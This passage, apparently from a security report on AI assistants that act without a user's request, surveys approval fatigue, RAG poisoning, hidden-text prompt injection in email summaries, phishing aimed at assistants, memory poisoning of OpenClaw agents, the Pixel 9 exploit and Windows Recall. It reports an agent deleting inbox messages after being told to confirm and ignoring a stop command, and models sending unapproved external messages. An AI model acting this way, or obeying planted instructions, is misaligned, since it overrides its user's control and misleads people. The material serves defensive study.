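A user who is present can't always control the agent either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A waiting user therefore offers some protection against visible mistakes, but little against an attacker who has considered what the user will see.

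### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

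Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But other evidence supports them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

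People approve actions selectively when they understand what they are being asked. Yan had participants without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the extra ones. Among the extra actions, about 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was traveling. None of the extra actions was an attack, so the study shows how people respond when an assistant does more than it was asked, but not how they would respond if it were hijacked.

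Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety. Still, users can compare a plan with what they had in mind more easily than they can a single command, which suggests that approval works best when users are asked about something close to their request, in terms they recognize. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that approval protects users only from the effects they are asked about, so reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the effects that matter.

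A scheduled task can pause for approval, as ChatGPT's do, or hold a prepared action until someone releases it. But the user, who may be busy with something else, then has to work out why the assistant is proposing to send an email, which they would already know if they had just asked for it.

### Instructions given in advance

A standing instruction such as "sort my incoming mail" provides some of the protection of a fresh request. A check can reject an attempt to send a file, because sorting mail doesn't require sending files. But the instruction can't specify in advance which messages are relevant, and the user may be asleep when the system acts on it.

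Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The assistant carried out about 60% of the extra actions in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions case by case, and they approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan treats this approval rate with caution, because people saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the extra actions they covered, but participants chose "never" only 16 times.

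Clear prohibitions also helped in a test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. An email from a colleague asked for a task the assistant could do and for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

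The researchers also found that agents interpret new instructions too broadly. Each of three models had permission to handle certain requests from a particular sender, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier requests, the models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rate dropped to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for the other two. A standing instruction is therefore riskiest at first, and users can reduce the risk by stating what the assistant must not do.

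### The case for starting early

Waiting for a request can also make an assistant less safe. Someone who has asked a question wants an answer within seconds, which leaves little time for checks. An assistant that processes messages overnight could have several models examine a suspicious message, or search the company's records for the approval that an email mentions. The records check is one of the remedies for the ambiguity in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, and the assistant can do it without the user.

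Automated checks also avoid reviewer fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over long sessions. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Most of that result is due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without the check. The bigger limitation for work no user requested is that the check depends partly on whether an action fits what the user intended. Without a request, it would have to rely on a standing instruction or the developer's description of the feature.

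Early reading can also warn the user before they, or their assistant, act on a hostile message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Llama 3.3 summarize 4,300 emails containing injections written by people and flag anything suspicious. It flagged 89.8% and sent no emails. The version with extra training against injections also sent none, but it flagged only 54.6%. An attacker can do little with a scanner that can only raise an alert, so early warning is a good reason to read some mail before the user asks. The user still can't assume that an unflagged email is safe, since emails that merely claim a plausible permission are much harder to recognize.

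### Acting, asking or waiting

Researchers were studying when software should act unasked before language models existed. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. Among other things, such a program should consider whether the user has attention to spare, ask when it is uncertain, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and do less but do it correctly when it can't be sure. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

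Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *b* the benefit of taking it if they do, and *c* the harm of taking it if they don't. Acting is better than waiting when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). The program therefore has to be more certain that the user wants the action when taking it by mistake would do more harm.

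In an example with invented values, sending a reply to the supplier is worth 4 if the user wants it and −16 if they don't. If the assistant can't ask first, it should send the reply when *p*, the probability that the user wants it, is above 80%. Asking first is worth 3 if the user wants the reply and −1 if they don't. With that option, the assistant should wait when *p* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 94%, and send the reply without asking only when it is above 94%.

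If nobody is there to answer, the threshold for acting falls back from 94% to 80%. An assistant that followed the formula would therefore send some replies on its own that it would have asked about if the user had been present. Saving the question until the user returns avoids this but delays the reply. LookOut defaulted to caution when a question went unanswered. Its animated character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

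Horvitz's method assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the program. LookOut estimated *p* from the text of the message, which the sender writes. An attacker who can make an email look like one the user wants answered can push the estimate above any threshold, much as the forged permissions did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. A fixed prohibition is safer than a threshold for actions an attacker would benefit from. LookOut did not need such a prohibition because the user had already opened the message, saw the proposed appointment on the screen and could correct it before saving.

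## Decoding and indexing before a message is opened

LookOut did nothing until its user opened a message, but phones and computers now process much of what they receive before then. The software that does this can't follow written instructions, but it can still do harm. The best-documented case is the Pixel 9 exploit, in which one type of audio file was enough to start an attack on the whole phone.

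### A decoder that few messages need

Google Messages decodes audio attachments as they arrive so that it can transcribe them. On most Android phones, transcription added the audio decoders to what security researchers call the zero-click attack surface, the code that a stranger can reach without any action by the victim. According to Project Zero, the app tries every decoder on the phone, including Dolby's, whose formats are mostly for films and television. Android phones can't record in these formats, so genuine voice messages almost never use them. *When AI Features Create Zero-Click Exploits*, a Google Cloud Security podcast episode with one of the researchers, describes the exposure as inadvertent.

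The flaw in Dolby's decoder was an arithmetic error. A Dolby file can contain blocks of extra data, and it records the size of each. The decoder rounded that size up and reserved that much memory. But the format set no limit on the recorded size, and a number close to the largest the decoder could store became a tiny one when rounded up, like an odometer rolling over to zero. The decoder then reserved too little memory and copied in more data than would fit, overwriting neighboring memory. Project Zero exploited this to run its own code in the decoding process, using several audio files that could all be attached to one message.

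Android places a program's data at random memory addresses, so the attacker had to guess, and the exploit worked about once in 255 attempts. A wrong guess crashed the decoder, but it restarted about three seconds later, and the attacker could send the files again. At one attempt every three seconds, success would take about 13 minutes on average.

The decoder runs in a sandbox, so an attacker who controls it does not yet control the phone. Project Zero (2026) escaped the sandbox through BigWave, the driver software that operates the Pixel's video-decoding chip. A program could submit a video job, stop waiting after 16 seconds and release the job's memory while the driver was still using it. The exploit filled that memory with its own data, which made the driver overwrite parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers then had the phone take a photo and send it to a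 server. The attack did not depend on speech recognition or a language model.

### Weeks to exploit, months to repair

Project Zero found the Dolby flaw in less than two days and the driver flaw in less than one, after several weeks of preparing tools. It estimates that exploiting the Dolby flaw took eight person-weeks and that a basic exploit for the driver took three. Two protections that should have slowed the work were missing on the Pixel 9. A filter on the decoder's requests to the operating system would have added at least a month, and effective randomization of kernel addresses would have added about six weeks. Even so, a well-funded attacker could pay for the full effort. Project Zero also sees strong evidence that companies selling exploits already have ways into the kernel on most Android devices, in which case they would need only the Dolby flaw.

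The repair took much longer. Project Zero reported the flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025, and Samsung shipped the first Android patch 139 days later, on 12 November. Pixel owners waited another 54 days, until 5 January 2026. The flaw became public on 15 October, so anyone could read about it for 82 days before Pixel phones were patched.

Part of the delay came from how the companies rated the danger. Android rated the Dolby flaw "Moderate" because the decoder runs in a sandbox. The driver flaw, which breaks that sandbox, also started at "Moderate", because an attacker would first have to get into a restricted process such as the decoder. Each rating depended on the other barrier holding. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw "Critical", and Android has since said it will do the same for similar flaws.

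Project Zero recommends removing Dolby's decoder and other uncommon ones from the automatic path. Most voice messages use a handful of formats, so transcription would still work for nearly everyone. The phone could still decode an unusual file if the owner chose to play it. An attacker would then need the victim to play the file, although the decoder's flaws would remain. Waiting to decode any audio until the owner opens the message would also protect against flaws in the common decoders, but the owner would have a short wait and couldn't search unopened voice messages.

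iPhones and Macs contain the same Dolby decoder, but Project Zero has not been able to exploit the flaw on them so far. Apple compiled the decoder with a setting called -fbounds-safety, which adds a check that data stays within the memory reserved for it. The check stops the faulty copy before it overwrites anything. It makes the software somewhat slower, but it protects the user whether the audio plays on request or the phone decodes it unasked.

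A follow-up on the Pixel 10 strengthens the case against running rare decoders on strangers' files. Project Zero (2026) adapted the Dolby exploit with few changes. The phone replaces the BigWave driver with another maintained by the same developers. The researchers found a serious flaw in the new driver in two hours and wrote an exploit for it in less than a day. Google fixed this flaw in 71 days. The combined attack works only on phones without the Android updates released since December 2025. Still, the sandbox around the decoder failed on two successive models, both times because of a video driver that isn't needed to decode audio.

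### What each kind of index can do

Before software can index a document, it has to extract the text, and this step can remove evidence that some of the text was hidden. A PDF may contain text that no human reader would see, such as instructions in white letters on a white page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test files for such hidden instructions, points out that the extracted text no longer carries the layout that made it suspicious. A filter that works on the extracted text can check only the words. Extraction software could help by recording which passages were visible on the page.

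The extracted text then goes into an index. Building an index of labels or summaries requires a language model to process the text, and if an email contains the sentence "Forward this mailbox to the following address", the model may follow that instruction. A word index or vector index cannot carry out the instruction.

*Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) describes an index of this kind for construction records. A language model first extracts the date and time of each meeting from its minutes. Once the index exists, a model rereads every document, lists the main subjects with short descriptions, and merges similar ones, and the system stores the results. The system also uses a model to reject irrelevant or malicious questions, including attempted prompt injections. That check covers what users type, but a hostile document would already have reached a model during indexing.

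The risk is small for minutes written by a project's own staff. In a mailbox, the same method would have a model read every stranger's text before the owner had asked for anything. An indexing model without tools can't forward the mail, but it can write a false description that other models may later rely on.

| Index | What builds it | What planted instructions can do during indexing | What planted text can do later |
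|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Ordinary code | Nothing | Match a search by using the likely words |
| Vectors | A neural network that outputs numbers | Nothing | Match a search by resembling the likely question |
| Labels or summaries | A language model | Change what the model writes | Match a search and mislead whoever reads the notes |

### How planted text wins a search

A vector search ranks passages by how closely their subject and wording match the question, not by truth or authorship. A forged email about a supplier's new bank account can therefore rank as high as a genuine one.

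According to *TRIS* (2026), PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic demonstration of this against language models that use retrieval. Each planted document had one part written to get it retrieved and another to produce a false answer. When the attackers did not know the search model's internals, they repeated the expected question in the document. Five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. But Chang and colleagues later found that repeating the question helps little in realistic collections. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also makes planted documents easy to filter out.

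Newer attacks avoid the repetition. Jung and colleagues hide hostile passages among harmless ones and replace some words so that the planted documents do not all look alike. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses only one document per question and needs no access to the internal parameters of the search system or the answering model. The document presents the false answer as an update and explains why the old answer no longer holds. An email assistant could not easily reject all such messages, since people often write to say that a meeting has moved or a price has changed.

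An attacker may also need very few documents relative to the size of the collection. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tested this on a sample from a collection of 21 million passages, about the size of Wikipedia. Planted text made up 0.016% of the passages and reached the top ten results 74.2% of the time. The same share of a 50,000-message mailbox would be eight emails, although an attack tuned to encyclopedia articles might do better or worse on mail. Human reviewers flagged the planted text far less often than the garbled text of some other attacks. They found it slightly more suspicious than genuine text, but that difference could be due to chance.

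One way to find planted documents is to look for groups of unusually similar documents. *GuardRAG* (2026) found that in 896 of 900 cases from three attacks, the planted documents were closer to each other than to genuine ones. In 862 cases, they all fell into a single cluster, which the defense could remove. This works well against an attacker who plants several similar documents, but there is much less similarity to detect when the attacker plants only one, as in *ToxicRAG*, or deliberately makes them dissimilar. Jung and colleagues also found that an older clustering defense, TrustRAG, reduced successful attacks but made the system substantially worse at answering questions that depend on retrieved documents.

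Defenses can also be slow. In Qian's test, a combination of checks on the search results and the answer reduced the attack's success rate to 25.6%, but responses took six times as long. Even the strongest configuration let 21.3% of attacks through. *GuardRAG* also filters search results, so it runs while the user waits. A system could check each document's sender and source when it builds the index, without delaying any answer.

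The consequences depend on who shares the index. A hostile email in one person's mailbox can affect only the answers that person gets. Companies also index support tickets and product reviews, which outsiders can write. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) warns that one planted document in such an index can affect every user whose question retrieves it, long after the attacker submitted it.

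As with EchoLeak, building the index later would not stop these attacks, because a planted document can match a search no matter when the software indexes it.

### Windows Recall

An index can also do harm without containing planted text, because it gathers private information in one place. The best-known example is Recall, a search feature that Microsoft announced for Windows in May 2024. It automatically takes a screenshot every few seconds and analyzes it so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. This usually happens long before any search, and often no search follows.

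Microsoft originally designed Recall to be on by default, and users could turn it off only after setting up the computer (Brinkmann, 2024, *TotalRecall*). Brinkmann describes a free tool, also called TotalRecall, that could search Recall's entire database. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that passwords, financial information and private keys ended up in unsecured text files. It also reports that a former Microsoft employee called Recall a "new security nightmare" and that Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft how it would protect users. Microsoft postponed the release several times.

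Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign, which made Recall opt-in. The computer now encrypts the pictures and decrypts them only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator can't read. To search, the user must sign in with Windows Hello, which recognizes a face or fingerprint and accepts a PIN as a fallback. The computer also encrypts the vector index, because the numbers in it may reflect private information in the pictures.

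The redesigned Recall also has a filter meant to keep it from storing passwords, identity numbers and payment card numbers. When The Register tested the filter, it caught most of what it should, and the reviewer called it "good, but not good enough", as quoted by Chipp.in.

In 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had already broken the original version of Recall, released a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded. To show its pictures to the user, Recall decrypts them and sends them to an ordinary display program outside the enclave. The tool inserts itself into this program, waits for the user to sign in, and copies what arrives, according to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*. It doesn't need administrator rights. Even if the user never signs in, the tool can take the most recent picture and delete the whole database, according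 to Windows Central.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April the company decided that it was not a vulnerability. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the attacker must already be running software under the user's account, and that Microsoft considers the tool's behavior consistent with Recall's documented design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft and quotes Hagenah calling the enclave "rock solid". According to PC Gamer, Hagenah's complaint is that "the trust boundary ends too early".

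Microsoft has a point, since malicious software running under someone's account can usually read their files anyway. But Recall also stores pictures of things the person looked at and never saved. Microsoft also wrote in 2024 that sign-ins would time out to restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the user, and Hagenah's tool rides along in this way. The tool does not break the enclave, but it shows that the redesign gives little protection once malicious software is on the computer and the user opens Recall.

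Recall is still available, and Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still labels it a preview. On company-managed computers, Windows removes it unless an administrator allows it, according to Microsoft's documentation. Overclock3D's *We win?* quotes an early 2026 Windows Central report in which unnamed sources said Microsoft believed the current version had failed and was looking for ways to develop the idea further.

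In October 2026, reporters found a Microsoft test app, Project Pantheon, that stores only what the user chooses to save. Frischholz, in *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?* (German for "Without a privacy disaster?"), presents it as a new version of Recall, but Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, notes that Microsoft has not confirmed a connection to Recall or a release. Letting users choose what to save keeps most secrets from being stored by accident, but users have to guess what they will want to find later. The test version could also let outside AI tools such as Claude and Cursor read the saved material, so more programs might have access to it even though less is stored.

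Automatic recording continues, though. OpenAI now offers Mac users a feature called Computer History that lets ChatGPT remember their activity, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*.

### Copies that outlast the original

Signal, a private messaging app, lets people set messages to disappear after a certain time. If Recall takes a screenshot while such a message is on the recipient's screen, the screenshot remains after the message disappears. Signal therefore began blocking screenshots of its Windows app in May 2025, by default on Windows 11 (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The recipient can delete Recall's screenshots by date, app or website and limit how long the computer keeps them, but the sender can't do either and may not know that a copy exists.

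Deleting something from an index can be difficult even for its owner. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains bank details and the recipient deletes the email. The search software may still hold the extracted text, a vector and a model-written summary, and has to remove them all. The text and the vector are easy to find because they belong to one email, but a summary that draws on several emails is harder to correct. In a system that merges its descriptions, as the construction index does, a deleted document's contribution would remain until the software rewrote the merged description. Content from a hostile document would remain in the same way after an administrator found and deleted the document.

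Permission changes cause a similar problem. If an employee moves to another department and loses access to a folder, an index that recorded permissions when it was built may keep showing them passages from that folder. The software can prevent this by checking permissions at every search. But that check is not enough when a summary draws on several folders and the employee can still open only some of them. The system would have to withhold the summary from anyone who can't open all of its sources, or write a separate one for each group of readers.

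## Summaries and memory notes written without a request

People and other software rely on the text a model writes, even when it has no tools and can't send messages, delete files or make payments. A news alert on a locked phone may be the only news the owner reads that morning, and a note in an assistant's memory may shape its advice weeks later. The model can make mistakes in either, and outsiders have found ways to cause errors in both deliberately.

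### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries condense alerts into a line or two as they arrive. They reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in Britain that December. Within days of the British release, a phone combined several BBC News alerts into a summary that began with the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive. The BBC complained to Apple and reported the error on 13 December. It found the summary's other items, on Syria and South Korea, accurate.

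In November 2024, the feature had also summarized a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu as saying that he had been arrested. In January 2025, it summarized a BBC alert about a world darts championship semi-final as saying that a player had won the championship, though the final had not yet taken place.

The false summaries appeared without any attack on the phones. The software had to fit several headlines, each already a summary, into about the space of one. When text is compressed that much, dropping a single word, such as "warrant", can make a true headline false. The result also appeared under the BBC's name and icon, with only a small symbol to show that Apple's software had written it. Someone who asks an assistant for the news knows that software wrote the answer, but the owner of this phone hadn't asked for a summary and had good reason to think the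 BBC had written it.

Apple first promised clearer labels. In January 2025, with iOS 18.3, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized all other summaries. Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26 that September for users who opted in, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

These changes make it easier to see who wrote a summary, and fewer people receive summaries they didn't want. They don't make the summaries more accurate. The known harm is that people read false news under the BBC's name. It is unclear whether anyone acted on it.

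### Hidden text in email

The sender of a message can also make its summary misleading on purpose. Fox News describes a demonstration by Marco Figueroa of 0Din, Mozilla's program for reporting flaws in AI systems. Figueroa hid instructions in an email by making the text white and setting its size to zero. Gmail did not display the instructions, but Gemini still received them. Its summary could then include a false security alert that seemed to come from Google. The attack worked only after the user requested a summary.

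In March 2026, researchers at the security company Permiso got similar alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries, according to *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026). Because the manipulation is in the email's text, it could in principle affect a summary whether or not a user had asked for it. In both demonstrations, an assistant people already used showed them a warning they might distrust in a stranger's email.

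In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, measured the effect in a laboratory test in August 2026. Gibney built a small Outlook add-in, with none of the usual safeguards, that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The add-in joined the email's headers and body into one block of text and told the model only to summarize it.

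The test email concerned a meeting with a supplier and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. A person reading it saw 537 characters, but the model also received 472 characters of hidden instructions. These gave a different amount and date and told the model not to mention the change. In all ten runs, the summary gave the wrong meeting date and an invoice amount of €46,200. It also left out a contact's name and a deadline, both of which appeared in all ten summaries of a clean version of the email.

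Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero, so the ten runs on the same email were close to one run repeated ten times. The ten-out-of-ten result shows that an email can completely mislead an unprotected summarizer, but not how often this would happen with a commercial product.

Gibney doesn't say whether the add-in summarized each email on arrival or waited for a click. The summary would have been equally wrong either way, but a reader who opened the email before asking for a summary might have noticed the error, because the real amount would have been on the screen. Someone reading a digest of the whole inbox may never open the email.

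### A forged message in plain view

Gibney recommends, among other defenses, giving the model only the text that the recipient can see. A second test, in September, showed the limits of this defense. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the six new test emails. Each contained a forged message that looked like a more recent part of the same conversation, with its own fake sender, date and subject line. Gibney put the forged message in plain view, after 30 blank lines, or in hidden text, and tried each placement with and without an explicit command to the model.

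All 60 summaries, ten for each email, contained the false amount and date, even when the email had nothing hidden and no command, according to 三村 (2026) in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (Japanese for "AI email summaries can be steered to false information even without hidden text"). Adding a command also made the summary omit all four genuine facts that Gibney was tracking. Without a command, the 30 blank lines alone made it omit half of them.

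A later message in a conversation usually replaces an earlier one, so the forgery works on a model as it might on a hurried person. The simplest version contains no hidden text or commands, so a filter that looks for them would miss it. The mailbox does contain evidence of the forgery, because the supposed second message never arrived as a separate email. A summarizer could check for this, but only if the software gives it more than a single undivided block of text.

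This test used the same kind of unprotected summarizer, again with the temperature set to zero. 三村 stresses that the test was a laboratory demonstration, not a real attack campaign.

### Phishing with two readers

Real attackers have also started writing prompts aimed at AI assistants. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* describes a scenario in which such an email sits in the inbox until an assistant retrieves it while helping with a task. As in EchoLeak, a user's request triggers the model.

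*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Barracuda, an email security company, described a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The email had a password-protected attachment, which security software can't easily inspect, and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. In case the recipient ignored the email, it also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, which made the email look like internal mail.

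Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with hidden text instructing a summarizing assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee might then send money to the attacker, thinking the assistant had recommended the change. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, quotes the software developer Apollo Raines, who points out that people have learned to distrust the email but not their AI assistant. A false task would fit naturally into a list of suggested to-dos, like the one in Gmail's AI Inbox, although nobody has reported this attack working there.

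What triggers the attack depends on the recipient's software. Arntz imagines a user who ignores the email and then asks for a summary of the inbox. Mascellino writes more generally of "the system that summarizes their inbox", which could also run without a request. Forcepoint, which sells protection against such attacks, writes that workplace software increasingly summarizes and prioritizes email automatically, the kind of automatic inference that Nassi and colleagues warned about. Arntz adds that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts text from the email.

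Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which it fooled an assistant. The same information is missing for a campaign that another security company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers by someone posing as the head of their company. An expiring 10% discount put pressure on the recipient. The emails contained fabricated earlier messages, meant to convince people, and hidden instructions for email agents. Gibney's September test suggests that the fabricated messages could also mislead a summarizer, even without the hidden instructions.

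The largest count comes from Microsoft, whose Defender product caught almost 10,000 attempts at prompt injection by email in four weeks (Touil, 2026). The count excludes attempts that Defender missed, and it does not measure how many would have worked. Hidden characters alone do not reliably indicate an attacker's aim. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, of a type best known from attacks on AI models, to break up words such as "funding" so that ordinary mail filters would not recognize them. Detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

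Microsoft Defender now quarantines emails it identifies as prompt injection attempts before AI tools can process them. Microsoft (2026) offers this feature to organizations with certain paid plans and delayed its general release from September to October. The filter also processes mail before any user asks, but only to determine whether to quarantine it.

| Case | What starts the summary | Who caused the error | Harm shown |
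|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | Arriving alerts | Nobody; the model made a mistake | People read false news |
| Gemini demonstration | User's request | A researcher | None; a demonstration |
| Forcepoint tests | Not specified | A researcher | None; a test mailbox |
| Barracuda's campaign | Depends on the recipient's assistant | Real attackers | None reported |
| Sublime's invoice campaign | Depends on the recipient's assistant | Real attackers | None reported |

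The only automatic summaries in the table known to have misled people involved no attacker. The attacks and the weakness they target are real, but no public evidence yet connects the attacks to a victim.

### When the background shares a session with the user

A person who sees a misleading summary can check it against the original, but an assistant's memory is harder to check because its notes may not record their sources. Zhang and colleagues traced how this happens in OpenClaw, whose heartbeat wakes the agent on a schedule to look at sources such as an inbox, a news feed or a chat channel.

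By default, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation. This lets an agent that has just found an urgent email bring it up and discuss it with full knowledge of the conversation so far. But everything the agent reads in the background also enters the context window it uses to answer the user. The model receives a scheduled heartbeat run in much the same form as an ordinary message from the user.

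The chat screen does not display the scheduled prompt, the tool calls or their results. The user sees a message only when the agent decides that something needs attention. Otherwise, the agent replies with a fixed code and the software suppresses the reply.

Zhang and colleagues describe the danger in three steps. The first is exposure, when the agent reads a false claim during a scheduled run. The second is memory, when the claim remains in the session and may later enter the agent's long-term notes. The third is behavior, when the agent relies on the claim while helping its user. In their opening example, an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of some software. The user never reads the email, but when the user asks the agent to install the software days later, the agent picks that version.

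An attacker could use any channel that the agent checks. The researchers rated six channels and judged the possible damage greatest for email and workplace chat. These ratings are worst-case judgments, not measurements. The researchers tested a social network rather than email or chat because a single post there can reach many agents, and the agents' owners are unlikely to read the feed.

### A private copy of a social network

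Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, on which AI agents write the posts and comments. It opened in late January 2026 and within weeks claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents. Zhang and colleagues used its open-source code to build a private copy called MissClaw, where they could plant false posts without misleading anyone's real agent and start each run with a fresh forum.

They set up five OpenClaw agents that differed only in personality, which OpenClaw users can define in a text file. One was bold, and the others were cheerful, curious, wise and skeptical. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Gibney's tests. The researchers wrote nine false claims, three in each of three domains:

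- In software security, posts recommended a version of a real program that had a known security flaw, although a repaired version existed.
- In finance, posts compared two invented cryptocurrency services and favored the one with a hidden weakness.
- In academic references, posts cited papers that do not exist.

None of the posts told an agent to do anything on its owner's behalf. In one of the software cases, an administrator announced that the team had tested version 3.2.1 of a sign-in package and that everyone should adopt it. Four other accounts agreed. That version has a flaw in how it checks signatures, which version 3.2.2 fixes.

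The agent later got an ordinary question, such as which version of the package to install. A run counted as misled if the agent recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited a paper that did not exist. Another instance of Haiku 4.5 judged the runs, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

### What 61%, 91% and 76% measure

The study's three headline figures measure different things, with the 61% coming from the first test and the 91% and 76% from the second. In the first test, the agent read one planted post during a heartbeat and got the question immediately afterwards, in the same session. The bold agent was misled most often, in 61% of its runs (which matches 22 of 36), when a moderator or the forum's owner had written the post and every comment agreed with it. Under the same conditions, all five agents averaged 47%, and the skeptical one was misled in 17% of its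 runs.

Agreement among the commenters mattered more than who wrote the post. The rate fell sharply if at least one comment expressed doubt, even when the author had authority. It stayed substantial if the post came from an ordinary account and every commenter agreed. This favors attackers, who can create a few accounts more easily than they can become moderators.

The second test examined whether a claim could outlast the session. The agent read the planted post, did unrelated tasks, and then received a request to save its notes. The request ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the whole session and save useful findings to the memory file. The researchers then started a new session and asked the question. In the third test, the agent browsed a forum with 20 posts, one of them planted, while additional harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw could trim older material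 from the context window as usual.

The table gives results without web search. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 45 runs.

| What the user said about saving | One post: claim saved | One post: misled later | One in 20: claim saved | One in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
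| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review everything and save | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

After the most explicit request, the false claim entered long-term memory in 41 of 45 runs (91%), and the agent later gave a misled answer in 34 of those 45 (76%). A claim that reached memory therefore misled the agent about five times in six. In the more realistic test with 20 posts, the claim entered memory in 13 of 45 runs, and the agent gave a misled answer in 8 of the 45.

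As the top row of the table shows, without a request to save, the agent saved none of the false claims and later gave no misled answers. The agent read the content unasked, but the study shows lasting effects only when the user asked it to save. The user wanted a record of the session and didn't know what else had entered it. OpenClaw's optional automatic saving might store false claims without a request, but these tests did not show that happening.

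The numbers are also small. In the test with 20 posts, a direct instruction led to six saved claims and a polite request led to eight, a difference that is most likely due to chance. All five agents ran on one small model, and a stronger one might be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their planted posts were fixed, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the agent.

A larger gap is that the researchers did not compare the agent reading a post during a heartbeat with the agent reading the same post at a user's request. The study therefore shows that background reading can mislead an agent, but not how much worse it is than reading on request. The researchers rely on an argument about sources for that comparison.

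### How a claim loses its source

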